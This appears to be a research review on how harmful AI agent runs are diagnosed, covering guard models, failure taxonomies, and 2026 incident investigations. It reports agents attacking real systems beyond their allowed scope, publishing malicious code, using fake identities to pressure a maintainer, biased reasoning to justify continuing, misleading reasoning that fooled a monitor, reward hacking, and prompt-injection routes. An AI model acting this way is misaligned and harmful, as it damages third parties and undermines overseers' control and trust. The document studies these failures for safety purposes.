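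Training on task success can teach agents to act without checking. *TAP* (2026) studies tasks in which skipping the check is quicker and usually harmless, but causes damage in a risky version that makes up about 10% of episodes. Agents that skipped the check earned more reward on average, even though the agent had skipped it in every harmful episode. Under ordinary training, the agents checked less and less. On one benchmark, all three models ended up breaking the safety rule in almost every risky episode.

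Progress Advantage would then mark the safe action as the mistake. For example, if training raised the probability of skipping the check from 50% to 90%, skipping would score +0.6β and running the check would score −1.6β.

One remedy is to include safety in the reward. *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which is unrelated to the study of customer-service agents with the same main title, multiplies two scores:

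*r*(τ) = *r*_c(τ) × *r*_s(τ)

Here *r*_c measures task completion, and *r*_s is 1 if the agent triggered none of a list of forbidden events and 0 otherwise. An agent that deletes the wrong volume gets no reward for the space it freed, and an agent that gives up a task it could have done safely also loses reward. But the list contains only events that software can detect, so it could include the deletion of a production volume but not the misreading that led to it.

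### Step scores trained on safety labels

Guard models address harm directly. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines their task as deciding before a tool call runs whether it is unsafe, based on the user's request, the history so far and, where available, the tool's description.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small guard model on artificial runs. For each unsafe run, a program chose one action as the first unsafe decision. It kept everything before that action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to finish the task. The training examples therefore included safe and unsafe actions in the same situation, so the guard couldn't rely on suspicious surroundings alone. They also included runs that used the same tools harmlessly.

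| Guard | Whole runs judged correctly | Single steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, built to screen text | 54.7% | 75.6% |

A guard can have respectable accuracy without recognising any unsafe actions if most of the actions it is tested on are safe. This happened with Qwen3Guard on one of the two sets of single steps. AgentDoG had the opposite problem in a separate analysis, where it recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones.

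A version of StepGuard trained on only two kinds of risk, malicious requests and hidden instructions in outside data, correctly judged 74.9% of cases involving six other kinds. Training on all eight raised this to only 76.8%. However, the test cases were short benchmark runs, and Zheng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover longer workflows.

None of these figures measures how often a guard finds the responsible step. In one comparison, StepGuard correctly judged 86.4% of unsafe examples and 78.4% of safe ones. If those rates held for every step of a 50-step run with one unsafe action, the guard would usually flag that action but would also flag about ten or eleven safe ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be right.

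Guard models can still miss skipped checks. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), these models and their benchmarks mainly test for forbidden actions. In the deleted-volume case, the guard should also check whether the agent has done everything the runbook requires before a deletion.

### Warnings during a run and evidence afterwards

A guard that warns during a run can prevent harm without identifying its cause. If it blocks the deletion at step 5, the data survive even if nobody notices the misreading. When Zheng, Li and colleagues attached StepGuard to a working agent on two benchmarks where attackers hide instructions in the data, attacks succeeded 77.3% less often, and the agent's score on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 points. StepGuard interfered more with harmless tasks on a benchmark of harmful requests, where their completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%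 while the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4.

A score used as evidence has to meet a different standard from one used to guard a live run, because a false alarm may direct the investigation at the wrong step rather than just cause a short delay. The investigator also has to decide whether to give the scorer the whole run or only the history up to the step, which is all a guard has. The known outcome can influence the score if the scorer has the whole run. Limiting the scorer to that history can help show whether the danger was recognisable at the time, which matters for fault.

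Warnings recorded during the run are useful even if the guard is often wrong. For example, they can show that the company had a warning at step 4 and that its software let the agent continue.

Scores become much weaker evidence once developers have used them to shape the agent's behaviour. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows this with robots that consider several possible actions and take the one a verifier scores highest. The verifier sometimes gave the highest score to an action it predicted would violate safety, because the action's task score outweighed the penalty. When the researchers excluded every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe, the robots still chose unsafe actions it had missed, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew.

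A search for high scores also finds the scorer's mistakes. If one candidate in 100 fools the scorer completely, a set of 100 will contain at least one such candidate 63% of the time. Training can have the same effect over many more attempts. An agent trained against a guard may learn to avoid whatever that guard detects, so an investigator should use a scorer that played no part in training the agent or choosing its actions.

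If the run can be restored, the investigator can also test the scorer on the incident by restarting the agent from a few steps and comparing the measured chance of harm with the scorer's prediction. If the two differ widely at those steps, there is good reason to distrust the scores for the rest of the run.

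## Failure taxonomies and what their labels show

A step score rates how bad a step was but doesn't identify the kind of mistake the agent made. To classify mistakes, researchers use a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of categories such as "ignored an instruction" or "misread a tool's output". A person or a language model reads the finished run and assigns one or more categories to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this as a common way to explain why agents fail, but doubt that it can explain much.

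### How researchers build a taxonomy

*CooperBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can work together, follows a typical procedure. The researchers collected runs, identified the failures and linked each one to the agents' conversation. They sorted the failures by hand and discussed disagreements until they shared a set of definitions. Then they adjusted a language model's labelling to match those definitions and had it label runs in bulk. Human experts independently labelled 50 of the runs and agreed with the model on 48.

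Agreement figures of this kind can make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs in which agents did scientific research, and revised the categories wherever they disagreed, over five rounds. Kappa, the agreement corrected for chance, was 0.85 in the last round. Someone with only the written definitions would probably agree with the experts less, because they had worked out together what the categories meant.

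### MAST

The best-known taxonomy is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived it from 150 runs of systems in which several agents share a task (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025).

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task; disobeys its role; repeats steps; loses the conversation history; doesn't know when to stop |
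| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation; fails to ask for clarification; drifts from the task; withholds information; ignores another agent's input; acts against its own reasoning |
| Verification | Stops too early; checks too little or not at all; checks incorrectly |

Human experts reached a kappa of 0.88 with one another. A model agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is probably that high because most failure modes are absent from most runs. The full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven systems.

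Later users have found it harder to agree. Luan and colleagues reduced MAST to four categories for their replay experiments and trained their annotators on practice runs, but three annotators working independently still reached a kappa of only 0.62 on a run's main category. They agreed more on location. All three chose the same point in the run as the earliest place to intervene in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the same answers and failure definitions, and the models still differed on the finer labels.

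### TRAIL, HORIZON and AgentErrorTaxonomy

MAST labels describe a whole run, while those in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) apply to spans, which are single logged operations such as a model call or a tool call. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs on research questions and software repairs. They used 20 categories covering reasoning, planning and system faults, and rated each error's impact as low, medium or high.

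About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. That share partly reflects the dataset's design, because Deshpande and colleagues added output limits and other constraints to the software tasks to provoke errors. System faults such as a failing service were rare, but the researchers warn that such faults can be catastrophic.

In spring 2025, the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research questions and 5% on the software repairs when both the category and the span had to be right. Newer models would probably do better, but the labels also limit what the scores show. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, for related problems, TRAIL's annotators sometimes marked the model's span and sometimes the tool's, and that the marked span may not be where the error began.

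HORIZON, the benchmark behind *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, has only seven categories: environment, instruction, false assumption, planning error, catastrophic forgetting, history error accumulation and memory limitation. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and used a model to label the failures. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61, while the model reached 0.84 with one human annotator. Agreement with one person is poor evidence that the model's labels are correct when two experts agreed less with each other.

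The categories overlap by design, and a run can fall into several. Two of them are easy to confuse. Under "catastrophic forgetting", an instruction is still in the text the agent reads, but the agent doesn't act on it. In one example, an agent told to leave sensitive system files alone later ran a script that deleted one. Under "memory limitation", the software has cut the instruction from that text or lost it in a summary. HORIZON found that planning and memory failures become dominant in longer tasks. For memory limitation, some of that increase follows from the definition, because a short run rarely fills the model's context.

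*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts errors by whether they arose in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. The paper's debugging method, AgentDebug, also reruns the agent from the critical step with feedback. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper does not explain how AgentDebug restores the run at that step.

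Counts from different taxonomies can't simply be added together. *Aegis* (2025), based on 142 failed runs, labels only the first subtask that went wrong and ignores slips that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the result. TRAIL's annotators marked an average of 5.7 errors per run, so the same agent would look far more error-prone under TRAIL.

### Labelling the deleted volume

The table applies two of these schemes to the deleted-volume case. Other annotators might choose differently.

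| Step | TRAIL | HORIZON |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Misreads the volume list | Tool output misinterpretation | False assumption |
| 4. Skips the backup check | Instruction non-compliance | Catastrophic forgetting, memory limitation or planning error |
| 3, 5 and 6. Plans, deletes, reports success | No obvious category | History error accumulation |

The labels make the case easier to compare with others. A company that finds "tool output misinterpretation" in twenty of its runs has a reason to look at how its tools present their results. HORIZON's label for the later steps also records that the agent was building on an earlier error.

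The skipped check has three possible HORIZON labels because the right one depends partly on whether the agent could still see the backup rule. Someone with only the agent's messages would have to guess which label applies.

*AgentRx* (2026) deals with this by having the judge answer yes/no questions before it chooses a label. Before it can label a step as a failure to follow instructions or a plan, for example, the judge has to consider whether the agent was pursuing the user's goal and whether it already had all the information it needed. The answers let another person see where they disagree with the judge, though the label can still be wrong.

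The careful agent and the careless one have identical records, so neither scheme can distinguish them. Both sets of labels also omit the loss of the customer data.

### Taxonomies made for harm

TRAIL's annotators rated each run for security on a five-point scale, but a rating for the whole run doesn't identify the dangerous step. HORIZON's categories don't account for harm. HORIZON applied them to incidents that a separate study, *Agents of Chaos*, documented with agents running on a system called OpenClaw. In one incident, an attacker posed as an agent's owner in a new channel and got it to carry out privileged commands. HORIZON labelled this a false assumption, the same category it uses when an agent wrongly assumes a database table has a certain column. The category covers both cases because each agent failed to check something, so the label doesn't show that one of them let an attacker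 in.

Taxonomies designed to classify harmful failures record more of this. The one behind AgentDoG, a guard model, classifies each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage followed. For the deleted volume, the entries might be a confusing tool result, an unchecked destructive action and permanent data loss. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems separates security failures from safety failures, and problems new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports, has a classification covering the kind of harm and who suffered it.

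Risk taxonomies tend to be worse than task-failure taxonomies at locating mistakes in a run. According to *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), risk taxonomies for language models usually describe risks of the model itself or the final result that users see, not where the failure occurred in the agent's workflow. An incident report labeled only "data loss" doesn't identify the step that caused the loss. An investigator therefore needs at least two labels for a harmful run, one for the damage and one for each suspected mistake.

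A taxonomy may also need a label for faults in the software around the agent. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) separates types of fault, their symptoms and their root causes, and discusses approval gates that fail because programmers implemented them incorrectly. If such a gate had let the deletion through without anyone's approval, none of the agent's six steps would show the fault.

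### The same labels in successful runs

A label identifies something that happened in a failed run, but readers can easily mistake it for the cause of the failure. The obvious test is whether the same label also appears in successful runs, and Cemri and colleagues report that verification failures are frequent in those too.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for three models. The last column of the table assumes an equal number of failed and successful runs.

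| Model | Failed runs with "incorrect verification" | Successful runs with it | Chance that a run with the label failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 65% |

This label separated failed from successful runs better than any other, but for two of the models it is only modest evidence that a run failed. Even the gap for Gemini is hard to interpret, because the label means that the agent approved a wrong result, and a failed run usually contains more wrong results to approve. Some studies, such as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), label only failures, so they can't compare failed runs with successful ones. *Ask Your Advisor* also points out that several MAST modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a system whose agents talk more has more chances to receive those labels.

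A label that is common in successful runs may still describe a cause. The careless agent in the deleted-volume case skips the backup check 90% of the time and misreads the list 10% of the time. The skipped check would appear in all of its harmful runs and in 89% of its harmless ones. Someone comparing those rates might dismiss the skipped check as a cause, even though always running the check would prevent the data loss. For the careful agent, the figures would be 100% and 9%, and the same omission would look like an obvious cause.

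### The ActBench re-analysis

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how labels can mislead, using an example about unsafe actions rather than failed tasks. They asked which route the successful attacks in ActBench, a safety benchmark, had taken to reach the agent. The benchmark has 300 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and a version containing an attack. A simple rule assigned a route to 266 of the pairs.

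| | Replies from online services | Local files, memory and tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs with an attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Service replies carried 84.9% of the successful attacks because the benchmark's designers had put 84.6% of all attacks there. Those attacks succeeded at almost the same rate as the rest. Someone who saw only the third row might wrongly conclude that service replies are by far the most dangerous route and spend the security budget there.

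Pakhomov and Nijkamp also compared the odds of success (successes divided by failures) for service replies and the other routes, adjusting for the kind of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. The odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 2.02. The data are compatible with the odds being twice as high for service replies as for the other routes, or considerably lower.

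Better labels would not have helped. A model reviewed 50 of them and agreed with every one, although it could see the rule's answer.

When the researchers restricted the comparison to attacks that the agent had demonstrably read, the two groups were no longer comparable, because they could find the moment of exposure in 97% of the runs with service replies but only 69% of the runs with local sources. Attacks from local sources had a higher success rate in this comparison, 65.8% against 58.5%. But the 69% fell below the 70% minimum the researchers had set before looking at any outcomes, so they declared that the question could not be answered from these data.

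Incident collections have the same weakness to a greater degree, because nobody knows how many agents skipped a backup check last year without consequences. A benchmark's designers at least know how many attacks they placed on each route.

### What shared categories are good for

Pakhomov and Nijkamp reasonably ask for a replay before anyone names the cause of a single incident, but people also use labels for decisions that don't depend on what caused a particular loss.

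One such decision is what to examine next. Huo and colleagues argue that studies of how agents fail help companies decide what to record, which safeguards to build and where people most need to supervise. If thirty incident reports from different companies all mention a skipped check, that is reason enough to test how often agents skip checks, even if the omission turns out to have mattered in only half the cases. Without a shared category, each report might describe the skipped check differently, and nobody would notice the pattern.

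Labels can also suggest changes to test. Cemri and colleagues changed the design of systems whose failures they had labelled and measured gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. Those results support the changes regardless of what the labels showed about individual runs.

People can compare failures only while they use the same categories, and agents are changing quickly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) introduces a taxonomy for agents that belong to different parties and keep their information private. Its categories match MAST's only approximately, and several sometimes correspond to a single MAST mode. Some have no MAST equivalent, and three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not apply. Huo and colleagues likewise find no unified scheme that covers tools, memory, communication and security together. Incident records should therefore include the evidence behind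 each label, so that others can relabel old cases when the categories change.

Label counts could eventually support causal claims too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method validated against interventions on a representative set of runs. An agency with 200 incidents labelled "skipped check" could replay a random 20 of them, both with the check restored and, as a control, with it still skipped. If restoring the check prevented the harm in 15 of the 20 and the control runs nearly always ended in harm, the agency could say that the label usually identifies a cause. It still couldn't say whether the label was right about any particular incident among the 180 it didn't replay.

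## How the 2026 agent incidents were investigated

In 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations in a series of incidents, many of them during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The investigators read transcripts, questioned the models and reran edited parts of the runs. They examined harmful runs, whereas the benchmark studies covered failed tasks.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The most detailed investigation is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026. It covers four incidents with Claude models, all during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a piece of secret data, the flag. The agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error let them reach real systems.

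In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. A system that installed the package leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third party's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and downloaded and deleted user data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's computer and read one person's private information.

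Anthropic initially missed the last of these, the Opus 4.6 run, because it overlooked the set of transcripts containing it when it searched about 141,000 others in July. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic used four methods and described the weaknesses of each.

| Method | What the investigators did | Main limits |
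|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compared what the model wrote before each action with what it did | Models don't write down everything that influences them |
| Follow-up questions | Cut the transcript off at a chosen point and asked the model about its situation | The wording of a question affects the answer, and the answers may be biased |
| Internal signals | Used tools that turn the model's internal values into words | One tool can make things up, and the other only scores single words |
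| Resampling edited transcripts | Changed part of the record, let the model continue and counted harmful actions | Edits and simulated tool replies differ from the original environment, and earlier harmful actions stay in the history |

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is debatable, since both kinds of evidence come from the model under investigation. Resampling is harder to set up well, but it measures what the model does.

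Language models graded most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check every grade. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### The run of 1,881 actions

The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. Between actions 60 and 69, it settled on its plan to publish a package, and it published the package around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to register an account. In its written reasoning, the model generally described the internet as a simulation.

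Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized from its tool outputs that it was acting on a real system. It showed each output from the run, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly read about 1% of the outputs as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and took no position on the other 27%.

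The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer a question that nobody asked the model during the run. But this can't explain much of the gap, because even among the outputs on which the model did take a position, it described fewer than 2% as real.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model answered that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. An investigator who asked only about the moment of publication would have missed the earlier answers and concluded that the model saw no danger.

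The figure jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction replaced the older history with a summary. The real systems had not changed, so the jump suggests that the text in the model's context affected its answers as much as the facts did.

The next experiment tested whether better evidence would have changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic restarted the run at action 67, just before the model committed itself, and edited the preceding tool output to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, roughly the same as without the edit.

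Only an explicit statement stopped the model from following its original route. When a tool reply explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued along that route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The original route therefore depended on the lack of such a statement. This is useful to know, even though it doesn't single out any of the model's steps.

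The reruns that Anthropic describes lasted between one and ten actions, while more than 1,300 actions separated the plan from the publication. They measure how likely the model was to take the next step, so they can't give the restart probability, which is the chance that the run would still have ended in harm. Measuring that probability with 20 full reruns from a single early step could take several hundred hours, because the runs in the four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

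### Momentum

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its course of action mainly because it had already started on it. To test this, the researchers restarted the run near its harmful actions and inserted a user message reminding the model that it could touch only the systems named in its task. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
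|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same instruction lost more than half its effect in three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

It is less clear that the model's own activity caused the decline. Moving the reminder earlier also put more text after it, and any text might have caused the decline. A test with three turns of neutral filler after the reminder, like the placebos used in ablation studies, would show how much of the decline came from the model's own actions.

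If this momentum effect is real, an investigator can learn only so much by resampling one late decision. The earlier actions stay in the history and the model will tend to continue them, so the late step will seem to have hardly mattered. To detect momentum, an investigator has to edit the history or restart the run from a point before momentum has built up. A practical safeguard would be to repeat the task's limits immediately before each risky action instead of only at the start.

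### A decision to stop that was probably lucky

The internal research model appears at first to have behaved better. An automatic timer had shut down its target partway through the exercise, and the model searched for it on the public internet. It then attacked a neighbouring system, identified the name of a real company at action 1,238, classified the company as out of scope and stopped.

When Anthropic restarted the model at that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Differences between the simulated and real tools can't easily explain this, because the model in the original run stopped at its first decision after that point, and the reruns reached that decision before any simulated tool had replied. If Anthropic restored the context exactly, the recorded decision was unusual for this model.

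That doesn't mean the attack would have gone on forever. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, the chance that it had stopped after *n* blocks would be

1 − 0.945ⁿ

which reaches 50% after about 120 actions. But the blocks may not be independent. A model that has just dismissed the company's name as part of the exercise may well dismiss it again, and could then continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth.

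The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model backed off in every rerun when they wrote that the environment was real, and in none when they wrote that it was simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off in 14% of reruns, more than twice the rate with no inserted text. The neutral opening is therefore the better baseline for measuring the effect of writing that the environment was real, which raised the rate from 14% to 100%.

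Anthropic made another change earlier in the run that had just as strong an effect. It added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of the point where the target had disappeared. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. At least for the research model, having no way to end the task seems to have mattered more than any one decision about the company it attacked.

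### Similar attacks with different causes

When asked follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have permission 75% of the time. The table shows how often it acted against the real company when Anthropic restarted the run with different additions.

| Addition to the record | Any action against the company | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass access controls |
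|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the user that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

A notice about permission made a large difference, but proof that the company was real made almost none. In the Mythos 5 run, however, the model's argument was always that nothing was real.

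The experiments show that the two models relied on different assumptions and would need different warnings, although someone using a failure taxonomy would probably label both runs a "false assumption". For anyone choosing between labels and replay, this is the strongest result in Anthropic's assessment, because the transcripts alone could only suggest that the assumptions differed.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July reading

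Anthropic had first described three of the incidents on July 30. It called them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence for this belief was that Claude repeatedly stated it in writing.

In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Slower methods led it to attribute them instead to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

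The follow-up questions gave further reasons to distrust the models' own accounts. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

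The same caution applies to confessions. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's working system, it admitted every time that it had no permission. That was correct, but the question had more or less suggested the answer. When a model changes its answer after a pointed question, the new answer doesn't necessarily show what guided it at the time.

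The internal signals were inconclusive. One tool's output described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5's text referred to a simulation. This is consistent with the model having doubts it never wrote down, but the tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

An agent's misleading account of its actions can also mislead a model that reviews the run. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the actions and tool results, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's run, however, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not written about the harm it caused. An investigator who uses a language model as a judge should therefore run it once with the agent's reasoning and once without.

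### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms of the behaviour, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, occurred in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined. The rate did not increase as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded the behaviour consistently.

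A probable contributor was Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company had trained two versions, one of them with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. It released the version without these exercises, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model worse.

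To test this, Anthropic took a saved copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and continued training it on a wider range of such exercises. This is counterfactual replay applied to training instead of to an agent's run. In 12 test scenarios, the new version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, and the released model averaged about 4.1. But there was only one alternative version, and two training runs can differ by chance, so the result is better evidence that the narrower range of exercises contributed to the bias than that it caused it.

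### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

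AISI named several contributing factors. The agents pursued their goal persistently, and the task was hard. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. The agents had open internet access, no monitor checked for this kind of behaviour, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with correct ones.

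The runs also affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. Part of the cause of what a later agent did may therefore lie in an earlier run, and any method that searches only one trajectory would miss it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a parallel study of the same runs, reports problems in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises what Anthropic found in the eight runs besides the worst one. In six of them, for example, the model repeatedly guessed at a password for the evaluation computer. A pattern across so many runs makes it unlikely that one unlucky decision caused the problems.

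AISI published its own detailed study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in October. The researchers restarted the worst run shortly before the model submitted the malicious code and gave the model an edited compaction summary of its earlier work. A simulator without internet access answered the tool calls for up to 50 turns.

The researchers prepared 16 clarifications, such as that the attack would affect real people and that the exercise did not cover them. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 reruns (95% interval 4% to 30%). As in Anthropic's experiments, only an explicit statement had a visible effect on behaviour, and the effect was large, though here it did not always stop the attack.

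The clarifications did change the model's answers. With about four in the summary, it usually answered direct questions by saying that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. If the researchers had only asked questions, they would have concluded that about four clarifications were enough.

They also questioned the model after every turn of the 25 reruns with all 16 clarifications. The longer it attacked, the more often it claimed that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the new tool results and judged that they suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of the 25 reruns and simulated in only one. This independently supports the trend that Anthropic found in the other Mythos 5 run.

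Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one, a model inferred from a file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every bad argument favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite view, so the researchers concluded that the models were probably reasoning towards an answer that let them continue.

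The original software-generated summary called the real people "personas", which could have encouraged the model to treat them as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording in all of their experiments, and the attack still continued, so the word wasn't necessary to keep it going. The word may still have helped to start the attack, but this remains untested. Restarting from earlier in the run, with and without the original wording, would show whether it did.

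### Two replications and a disagreement

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour would recur. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. AISI ran 100 scenarios several times each and counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

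| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 by far the worst Claude model, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and the program that ran its scenarios tried to provoke harm. Neither set of percentages is a good estimate of how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use.

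The two organisations disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training is the reason, citing its experiment with the two versions of Mythos 5. AISI found that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. This suspicion appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

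Anthropic's experiment is evidence that training matters, because it compared two versions of a model that had the same starting point. But it doesn't rule out AISI's objection, since the extra exercises could also have taught the model to recognize tests of its conduct.

A model that thinks its tools are fake may attack more freely because it expects no harm to follow. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. The figures for the newer Claude models may be too low, for a different reason.

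Investigators can test whether a newer model would have avoided an incident by letting it take over partway through the recorded run. When Anthropic ran this test from the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Mythos 5 itself held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. A company might cite such figures to show that it had fixed the problem, but they would be convincing only if the newer model did not recognize that it was in a replay.

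### OpenAI's cases and the independent reviews

OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by October 16, more than the other two organisations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In August, the company also published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. This result makes such training a plausible cause of that kind of attack, but it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's agents, which are different models with different training.

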